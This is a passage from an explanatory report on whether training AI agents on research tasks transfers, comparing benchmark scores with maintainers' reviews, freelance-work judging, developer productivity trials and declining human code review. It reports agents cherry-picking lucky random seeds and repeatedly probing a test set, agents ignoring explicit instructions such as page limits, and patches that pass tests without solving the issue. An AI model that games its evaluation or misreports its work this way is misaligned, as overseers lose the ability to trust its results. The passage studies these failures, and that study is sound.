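| Mind2Web 2 | Meeting many cited requirements | 28.6 | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Writing reports | 45.3 | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| LiveResearchBench | Writing reports | 74.1 | 56.3 | 61.3 |

Each agent did best on tasks like those it was trained on. Tongyi DeepResearch was trained on synthetic questions with a single answer, and it led on three of the four benchmarks in the upper half of the table. OpenResearcher was trained on a fixed collection and led on the benchmark that uses one. QUEST-30B led wherever an answer had to meet many requirements. Xie and colleagues took most of their SFT recordings from Tongyi DeepResearch, and their model outperformed it on one kind of research but trailed it on another.

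Two of those wins should count for less because the model was trained with grading schemes taken from the tests themselves. The rubric tree comes from Mind2Web 2, and the four headings for grading reports come from DeepResearch Bench. This objection applies much less to WideSearch and LiveResearchBench, where the model won by 17 and 13 points.

Tests of each training stage on a 35-billion-parameter version showed similar trade-offs. SFT improved most fact-finding scores but made reports worse than the original model's. It also lowered the score on BrowseComp-Plus, which allows only one search tool, because the model kept trying to call other tools it had used in training. RL on just 1,133 tasks then improved the reports substantially but slightly lowered the scores on HLE and GAIA.

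### Greenblatt and Patel on what small tasks can teach

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, believes that practice on small research tasks will carry over to building frontier models. He made this argument to Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. The tasks he has in mind resemble those of Cai and colleagues. A model might train an image classifier on eight chips, implement a specified idea, or find a subtle bug planted in a training recipe. Companies could make many such tasks, and he presumes that they already train on some.

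He argues that machine learning gives earlier feedback than mathematics, because a researcher who wants to halve the cost of a training run can tell when she is halfway there, whereas someone with an unfinished proof may not know whether they are close. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up, so many modest findings can amount to a large one. He also thinks that models have already transferred a good deal from their training to other work. He bets that a random sample of the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos would look very different from the work people give it, and he struggles to name any hard-to-check work on which models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4. For research on AI, he expects transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

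Patel accepts that contained tasks will produce excellent engineers, but he doubts that they teach a model to see a problem in a new way. In mathematics, he says, AI has produced impressive specific results, such as counterexamples to conjectures, but nothing like the invention of topology or group theory. His example from machine learning is scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. To discover them, somebody had to decide to study how models should grow, and the benefit appeared only later, in much larger models, whereas work on lowering a small model's loss gives feedback much sooner.

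Greenblatt replied that inventing group theory is among the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that models already make small conceptual advances in that direction. He also considers machine learning a shallow field because its important ideas, including scaling laws, are easy to explain once somebody has had them. Patel answered that the easy ideas may have run out by 2030. This exchange doesn't settle much, since an idea that is easy to explain may still be hard to think of. Both men said they don't know the recent mathematics in detail, so it is weak evidence for either side when they cite it.

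Patel and Greenblatt also disagree about what drove past progress. Patel attributes much of the progress in coding to environments and examples that encode expert judgment, and cites a report that Google is paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. If he is right, models need data from a new kind of work to become skilled at it. Greenblatt thinks that better ways of designing environments, and models that help build them, mattered more than additional experts. He guesses that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answered that oil is only a small share of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. The spending ratio doesn't measure how much performance would be lost without the data.

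Greenblatt and Patel come closest to agreeing on large experiments. Greenblatt says this is the part of AI research where models are most likely to fall short, because a company gets only a few tries and has to judge which settings to trust. As a test, researchers could train a model on thousands of small tasks and ask it, before and after training, to predict which of several changes will still help in a run 100 times larger. If its scores on new small tasks rose but its predictions did not improve, that would count against Greenblatt. Patel's doubts would look much weaker if a model trained mainly on contained tasks proposed a new research method that was absent from its training data, and independent researchers found it useful enough to adopt.

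The experiments above contain neither result. The scores of Cai and colleagues fit Greenblatt's view that training on small tasks transfers to other small tasks, which Patel doesn't dispute. The pattern in QUEST fits Patel's view that models get better at what they practice, but all the agents there were small compared with the models he and Greenblatt were discussing.

### Whether findings from small models hold in large ones

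Research training would be of limited use if an agent's discoveries worked only in the setting where it made them. Two Anthropic studies test whether such discoveries carry over to new settings, using agents that work on small models. The agents are Claude models that were already trained, so the studies test the transfer of methods the agents found, not of skills they learned during the experiment.

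In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the problem was to train a strong model using only the flawed labels of a weaker one. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. The teacher and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97 and cost about $18,000.

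The comparison favors the agents in one respect, because they could submit predictions for scoring on the test set as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues had hidden the labels, but an agent that tries enough variants will find some that happen to do well on one set of questions. The researchers caught agents cherry-picking lucky random seeds, among other tricks.

They then tested two of the discovered methods on mathematics and programming, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best one worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much worse for code.

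A trial on Anthropic's production system was less successful. The researchers applied a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small setting, which uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Anthropic's real training data, it improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within noise. The model's preferences on that data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they tried only a forced choice between two letters. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with. One trial of one method isn't enough to establish how often that happens, but a high PGR in the small setting evidently didn't guarantee a gain in the large one.

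*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports much better transfer. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed on each benchmark, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that neglects one benchmark therefore scores badly. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives 43%, while an ordinary average would give 63%. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged general ability.

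The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the smallest share for flattery and the largest for exploiting a flawed measure of success. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains also held in simulated adversarial conversations of several turns, and when the researchers used the methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

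The test on conversations is the cleanest of these. Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to carry forward, and then scored the larger models on that same benchmark. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the comparison was with no training instead of with a good existing method. Still, the methods had to do well on several benchmarks at once, which probably made them less dependent on the quirks of one dataset.

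As a human baseline, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried more than 150 methods for most faults. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison less as a contest than as evidence for dividing the work, so that people would choose or build the benchmarks and agents would search for methods.

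In an early trial on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on the ten faults. This is evidence that an automated researcher can be useful at full scale. It is weaker evidence that findings from small models carry over, since the agent worked directly on the large model, and it doesn't cover safety beyond those ten faults.

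Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that automating safety research will also require agents that perform reliably on vague tasks that are hard to supervise. It warns that training pressure on such tasks would leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Success on benchmarks can't rule out these mistakes.

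### The missing experiment

None of these studies links training on synthetic research tasks to research judged by independent people. Cai and colleagues evaluated the models they trained by the numbers the models' code produced, and Xie and colleagues had other models grade most of the reports. Anthropic's agents produced new methods, but neither Anthropic study varied how the agents had been trained, so nobody can say whether practice on research tasks made them better at research.

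A direct test would be to train two copies of one model for equally long, one on synthetic research tasks and the other on ordinary programming. Both would then work on the same unpublished questions, and researchers who didn't know which copy had done the work would decide whether to accept it. This would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 20% to 30%, reviewers would need to judge about 290 independent projects from each copy. If each project took a day to review, that would be 580 days of expert time, or well over two working years. Scoring the projects in detail instead of just accepting or rejecting them would reduce the number needed, provided that the reviewers agreed on how to score them.

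## Tests judged by people who do the work

Expert review is easier to arrange for models that developers have already trained. In several studies, software maintainers, researchers and other professionals have judged such models' work. These studies show how much automatic scores can differ from experts' decisions about whether to accept the work, but they can't show which training tasks helped, because none of them varied the training.

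### Patches that maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of patches written for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the 31 that had failed as a separate check on the tests.

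The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do. For each patch they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to mergeable. They didn't have the automatic checks that usually run on a proposed change, because METR had restored each repository to its state before the fix. To make allowances for the agents, METR deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from a model, although they may have guessed from the style or recognised a fix from their own project.

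METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so probably many of the rejections were over small matters on which maintainers differ.

To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the model gets an adjusted score of 50%. A patch that fails the tests counts as rejected. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human fix passes the tests.

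On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the test score, or 24.2 points below after adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 34% after adjustment.

Both scores are for the same attempts at the same issues, so their difference measures the grading gap on benchmark tasks, E_P[R − V], and not the generalisation gap. This grading gap is the unadjusted 34.9 points. The human fixes have a grading gap of 32 points, since all of them pass the tests and maintainers accept 68%. METR adjusts the models' results to avoid blaming them for disagreements between tests and maintainers that also affect human work.

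METR gives a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap of 24.2 points, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline rests on only 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 with a baseline of 81%.

Counting every patch that fails the tests as a rejection could also exaggerate the gap, if unfair tests fail valid patches. The maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This may not contradict OpenAI's audit, which found many unfair tests in the same benchmark, because one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not pick these patches at random.

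### Reasons for rejection, and the trend

A patch can pass lenient tests without resolving the issue, or resolve the issue but break other code. It can also work but be verbose or ignore the project's conventions, which METR counts as poor code quality.

Patches fell short for different reasons depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had more patches accepted, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. On many issues where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote a working patch that maintainers rejected for its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

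Test scores appeared to rise 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance. The table shows how much this difference depends on which patches are included, with standard errors in brackets.

| Patches included | Average gap, in points | How much faster test scores rose, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All except GPT-5's | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
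| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but METR calls the evidence on trends weak. The difference in trend shrinks by more than half without GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not the best on the benchmark when it came out. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. A single maintainer judged all of the pytest patches, so the large gap for that project may partly reflect one strict reviewer.

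METR also estimated the length of issue, in human working time, that each model could resolve 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most issues in the benchmark take similar amounts of time.

METR argues against inferring that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified could resolve 60% of real issues. It does not claim that the models can't write acceptable patches, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the problems. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

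### Larger changes

The issues in that study were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average in the sample METR used. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 had used changes averaging more than 500 lines. Its 18 issues came from two large open-source projects that had been part of METR's trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. The issues had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

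An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had gaps in documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other quality problems, and one didn't fully do what the issue asked.

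Four patches are a very small sample, since even if half of such patches were mergeable, all four would fail one time in 16. The reviewers were not maintainers of these projects, and they knew an agent had written the patches. The list of faults is more useful than the rate because it shows what the tests leave out. RL training that scored only the tests would have given all four patches full reward, so the model would have earned nothing more by writing documentation.

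METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four patches mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. By that estimate, much of the work was done when the patches passed the tests. Scoring such a patch 0 because it isn't mergeable is about as inaccurate as scoring it 1 because it passes the tests.

### Two unpublished research questions

Software has tests to compare with people's judgement, but open-ended research has no such automatic score, and blind peer review is unreliable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent did not see the papers, and each paper's authors then reviewed what it wrote. The agent could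 not have found the answers online or memorised them, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. One task was to find out whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was to design an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differ enough from the old to make the predictions less accurate.

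The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, but not because of the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to patch one bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors also thought the agents' opening hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

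Both agents stopped exploring early when those ideas ran into difficulties. The agent working on personality planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped after five hours with some encouraging results from the first. The other agent considered six approaches to the alarm and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificially altered data. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that none would work.

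Both agents could ask an AI reviewer for feedback on their drafts. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit for NeurIPS, which would have rejected both papers without review for breaking it.

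Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about the alarm with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its developer's own harness. This time the agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted naturally, which was an improvement. But it spent most of its $3,000 on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for larger experiments or writing, and the budget ran out in just over two days. The experiments were again underpowered, and the work again made no new contribution.

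Two cases can't establish how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had given a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate, both papers would still fail 49% of the time. The positive result about engineering needs fewer cases, because one success shows that the work is possible. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

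The study also has no human comparison like METR's 47 human patches. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. Nobody knows what score they would have given six days of work by another research group. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Such disagreement doesn't easily explain scores as low as 1 or 2, but it would matter for a paper near the acceptance threshold.

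Why the agents failed is a matter of how people interpret the logs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent, and that their coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had found nothing, which may have encouraged the negative paper about the alarm. Still, under any of these interpretations, an agent that stops looking after five of its planned 36 to 48 hours has made a mistake.

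The result is consistent with Dwarkesh Patel's doubt that practice on contained problems teaches a model to see a problem differently. It doesn't test that doubt, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which research tasks Claude Opus 4.8 was trained on.

### Freelance projects and office documents

Two large tests extend expert judgement to paid work outside software, and their results differ sharply. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI bought samples of finished work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, for an average of $41 per sample. After discarding unsuitable projects, they had 240, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project is a 3D model of a set of earbuds, with five animations of its features.

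OpenAI's GDPval instead uses tasks that professionals created for the test, 30 for each of 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the two tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240, mostly past freelance jobs | 1,320, written for the test |
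| Usual result | Videos, 3D models, designs | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Judges | Three trained evaluators, by majority | At least two experts |
| What counts as success | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is as good as the professional's work | An expert prefers it to the professional's work or calls it a tie |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

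Both scores have since risen, GDPval's to more than 85%, according to Understanding AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports new Remote Labor Index scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates this update to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1%, which differs from 15.8% by less than one project.

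The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index doesn't fall as projects take people longer. If anything, it rises slightly, so the length of the projects doesn't seem to explain the failures. Models still can't do some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours.

The kind of work is a better explanation. The first models' successes on the index were often in writing reports, collecting data from websites, or producing simple images and audio. The first two resemble GDPval's research and writing tasks. Most of the index is visual work, which models do less well and can't easily check. An agent can read its own report, but it has to open the image files and look at them to notice that a house changes shape from one picture to the next.

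The test conditions also put the agents at a disadvantage. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents worked on Linux, where Photoshop and some professional design programs don't run, and that the first evaluations allowed only an hour per project. Some failures were basic, with about 18% of the first deliverables containing corrupted or unusable files and 36% incomplete.

The different standards of success may add to the contrast. An expert who prefers one of two documents doesn't have to decide whether a client would pay for it. The index, meanwhile, compares a model's work with that of one particular professional. A second professional of equal skill would not match the first every time, so even excellent work would score below 100%, just as METR's maintainers did not accept every human patch. Without a human score on the index, nobody can adjust the 15.8% the way METR adjusted its acceptance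 rates.

The index's judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree 94% of the time.

The two tests differ in subject, standard and tools, so we can't tell from their scores how much each difference matters. Neither score measures the share of a job that AI can do. Both tests provide complete instructions and nobody to consult, so neither covers situations like the one with the billing colleague and the undocumented workaround. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that require teamwork or talking to the client.

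### An automatic judge on the same projects

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. It set the agent's threshold so that earlier models got the same combined score that human judges had given them, about 3%. It then used the agent to judge two newer models.

The automatic judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.33%. Both judged the same projects, so these differences of 11.7 and 10.5 percentage points are another grading gap. This gap is closer to E_Q[R − V] than the one on benchmark issues because the projects were commissioned work, although no developer is known to have used this judge in training.

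The gap was almost zero on the models used to calibrate the judge and appeared only with newer ones, probably because their work looks better at a glance. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at operating 3D software. Training a model on this judge's scores would have rewarded the attractive picture despite the crude 3D model.

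The judge still ranked the models roughly correctly. A developer could use the judge to compare two versions of a model, but not to tell a customer how often the work would be acceptable.

### Can feedback, instructions or newer models close the difference?

All of these studies used a fixed set of instructions, and most used models that developers have since replaced. One could argue that the acceptance rates are low because the studies used old models in an unrealistic way.

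The reply is strongest for small software patches. A reviewer could describe most of the faults in METR's August study in a sentence, such as missing documentation, and an agent told about them could probably fix many. By the figures from the March study, maintainers would accept about 39 of every 100 patches that pass the tests. Suppose that each round of feedback then made half of the rejected patches acceptable. METR did not test this, and the rate is invented. After one round, 70 would be acceptable, slightly more than the 68% for human fixes, and after two rounds 85. With two rounds of feedback, the maintainers would carry out about 190 reviews instead of 100. METR suggests a future study that compares how long agents and humans take to produce a finished patch.

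Newer models clearly do better on freelance projects. The score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, but the set-up also improved. The latest agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 better isolates the effect of the model, because both had these advantages. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high, although it costs more per token and had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50. About 84% of its projects still fell short, even after the second agent's criticism.

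Feedback helped least with research. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received plenty of feedback, much of it correct, but failed to use it well. Better instructions also helped little. After trial runs in which agents committed to an idea too early, the team told them to explore for longer and had Claude Fable 5 revise the harness to prevent the failures seen there. In the main runs, the agents still stopped exploring early. More reasoning did improve the papers, mainly their writing and their use of earlier work.

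An agent can act directly on a comment such as "add documentation", but if the comment is "the data don't support the conclusion", it has to find a better experiment itself. People may give more usable advice than an AI reviewer, but none of these studies let an expert coach an agent through several drafts. METR, Kirgis and colleagues, and the Center for AI Safety haven't reported human-judged results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Scores have risen fastest on the index, so a figure from July may already be too low.

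## Field studies of models at work

Field studies observe people at work, who choose which tasks to give a model, correct it halfway, and finish the job themselves if it gets stuck. An expert who reviews a model's work, by contrast, usually sees one finished attempt at a fixed request. Field studies measure the result in hours, merged changes or released software, so a disappointing result may have causes outside the model, such as too few reviewers or too little demand for more software.

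### Randomized trials with open-source developers

METR ran its first trial of this kind from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach recounts in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*.

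Demand can't explain this slowdown, because the developers chose tasks they wanted done. The total time included checking and correcting the model's code, so the trial measured how fast the developer and the model worked together. It also used tools from early 2025, which developers have since replaced.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero effect.

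The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has three tasks like that and seven others that each take 10 hours with or without AI. AI cuts the total time by 42%, from 130 hours to 76. If the developer submits only the other seven, the trial will show no benefit.

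METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Because so much changed between the trials, the difference between 19% slower and 18% faster isn't a clean measure of how much the models improved. After talking to participants, METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), used assumptions chosen to favor AI and estimated a 20% speed-up, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall.

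People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on how the question was worded. The two differ because people use AI for less valuable tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, even though the project had little need for it.

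Even the lower figures may be inflated. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

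METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a cheaper method, in which a model read 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real benefit.

### A company that set out to double its output

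In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

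Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. For example, if an adopter went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI would be a 1.25-fold increase in output (1.5/1.2).

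He and colleagues' main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

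The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, one of the AI tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the tool cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

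Automated approval had replaced much of the human judgment, so a merge is weaker evidence of human approval than it was. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, but for this reason it can't be compared with the maintainers' decisions in METR's study of patches. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though neither measure would detect code that works today but is hard to maintain.

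More reviewers would probably have helped, but the work itself also affects how much reviewing it needs. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written took 20% longer from first human review to merge, though they did not go through more rounds of revision. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests on GitHub merged faster on average than human ones. It suggests that agents may have received narrower tasks, which a comparison between different people's work doesn't rule out.

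Human review of code seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among "fleet operators", the share of pull requests that got a human review fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout. These operators had reviewed only about half of their pull requests in early 2024, before agents became widespread, so their existing habits explain part of the difference.

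In the company's newer repositories, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The models may be less useful on old code because it often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, like the billing department's workaround for the wrong dates. But the newer repositories also use more modern languages and tools, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

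### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work from writing code to releasing a product. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted AI tools, matching each with a similarly active developer. They then compared the adopter's later output with the match's output exactly one year earlier. The one-year gap matters because a developer who seems not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately.

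The table shows developers' estimated output relative to working without these tools. It combines the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
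| Releases | 1.3 times |

So commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model of production in which code is of little use without human effort at the next stage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. If code X and human effort H both start at 1 and have equal weight, which is an invented simplification, a stage with that elasticity produces

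Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. On this account, a better code-writing model adds little to output until people can review and release more code or AI can do that work too.

The figures fit this account but don't prove it, because the researchers chose the elasticity to match the shrinking gains. Code that needs extensive rework would produce a similar pattern, and the fault would then lie partly with the model. The measures also cover different groups: the analysis of commits includes about 17,300 adopters of Claude Code, while the analysis of releases includes only the 2,800 of them who had made a release beforehand. Developers may also put more changes into each release, so counting releases could understate what reached users.

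Demirer and colleagues looked at demand using data from four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have trouble finding them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out improvements to software that companies write for themselves, such as the billing system with the wrong dates.

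### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their own research their models do. The tasks are real and often long, but the companies choose what to measure, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's research organization up to August 2026. An agent judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, using only sessions where it could determine the outcome. In the last six months covered, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

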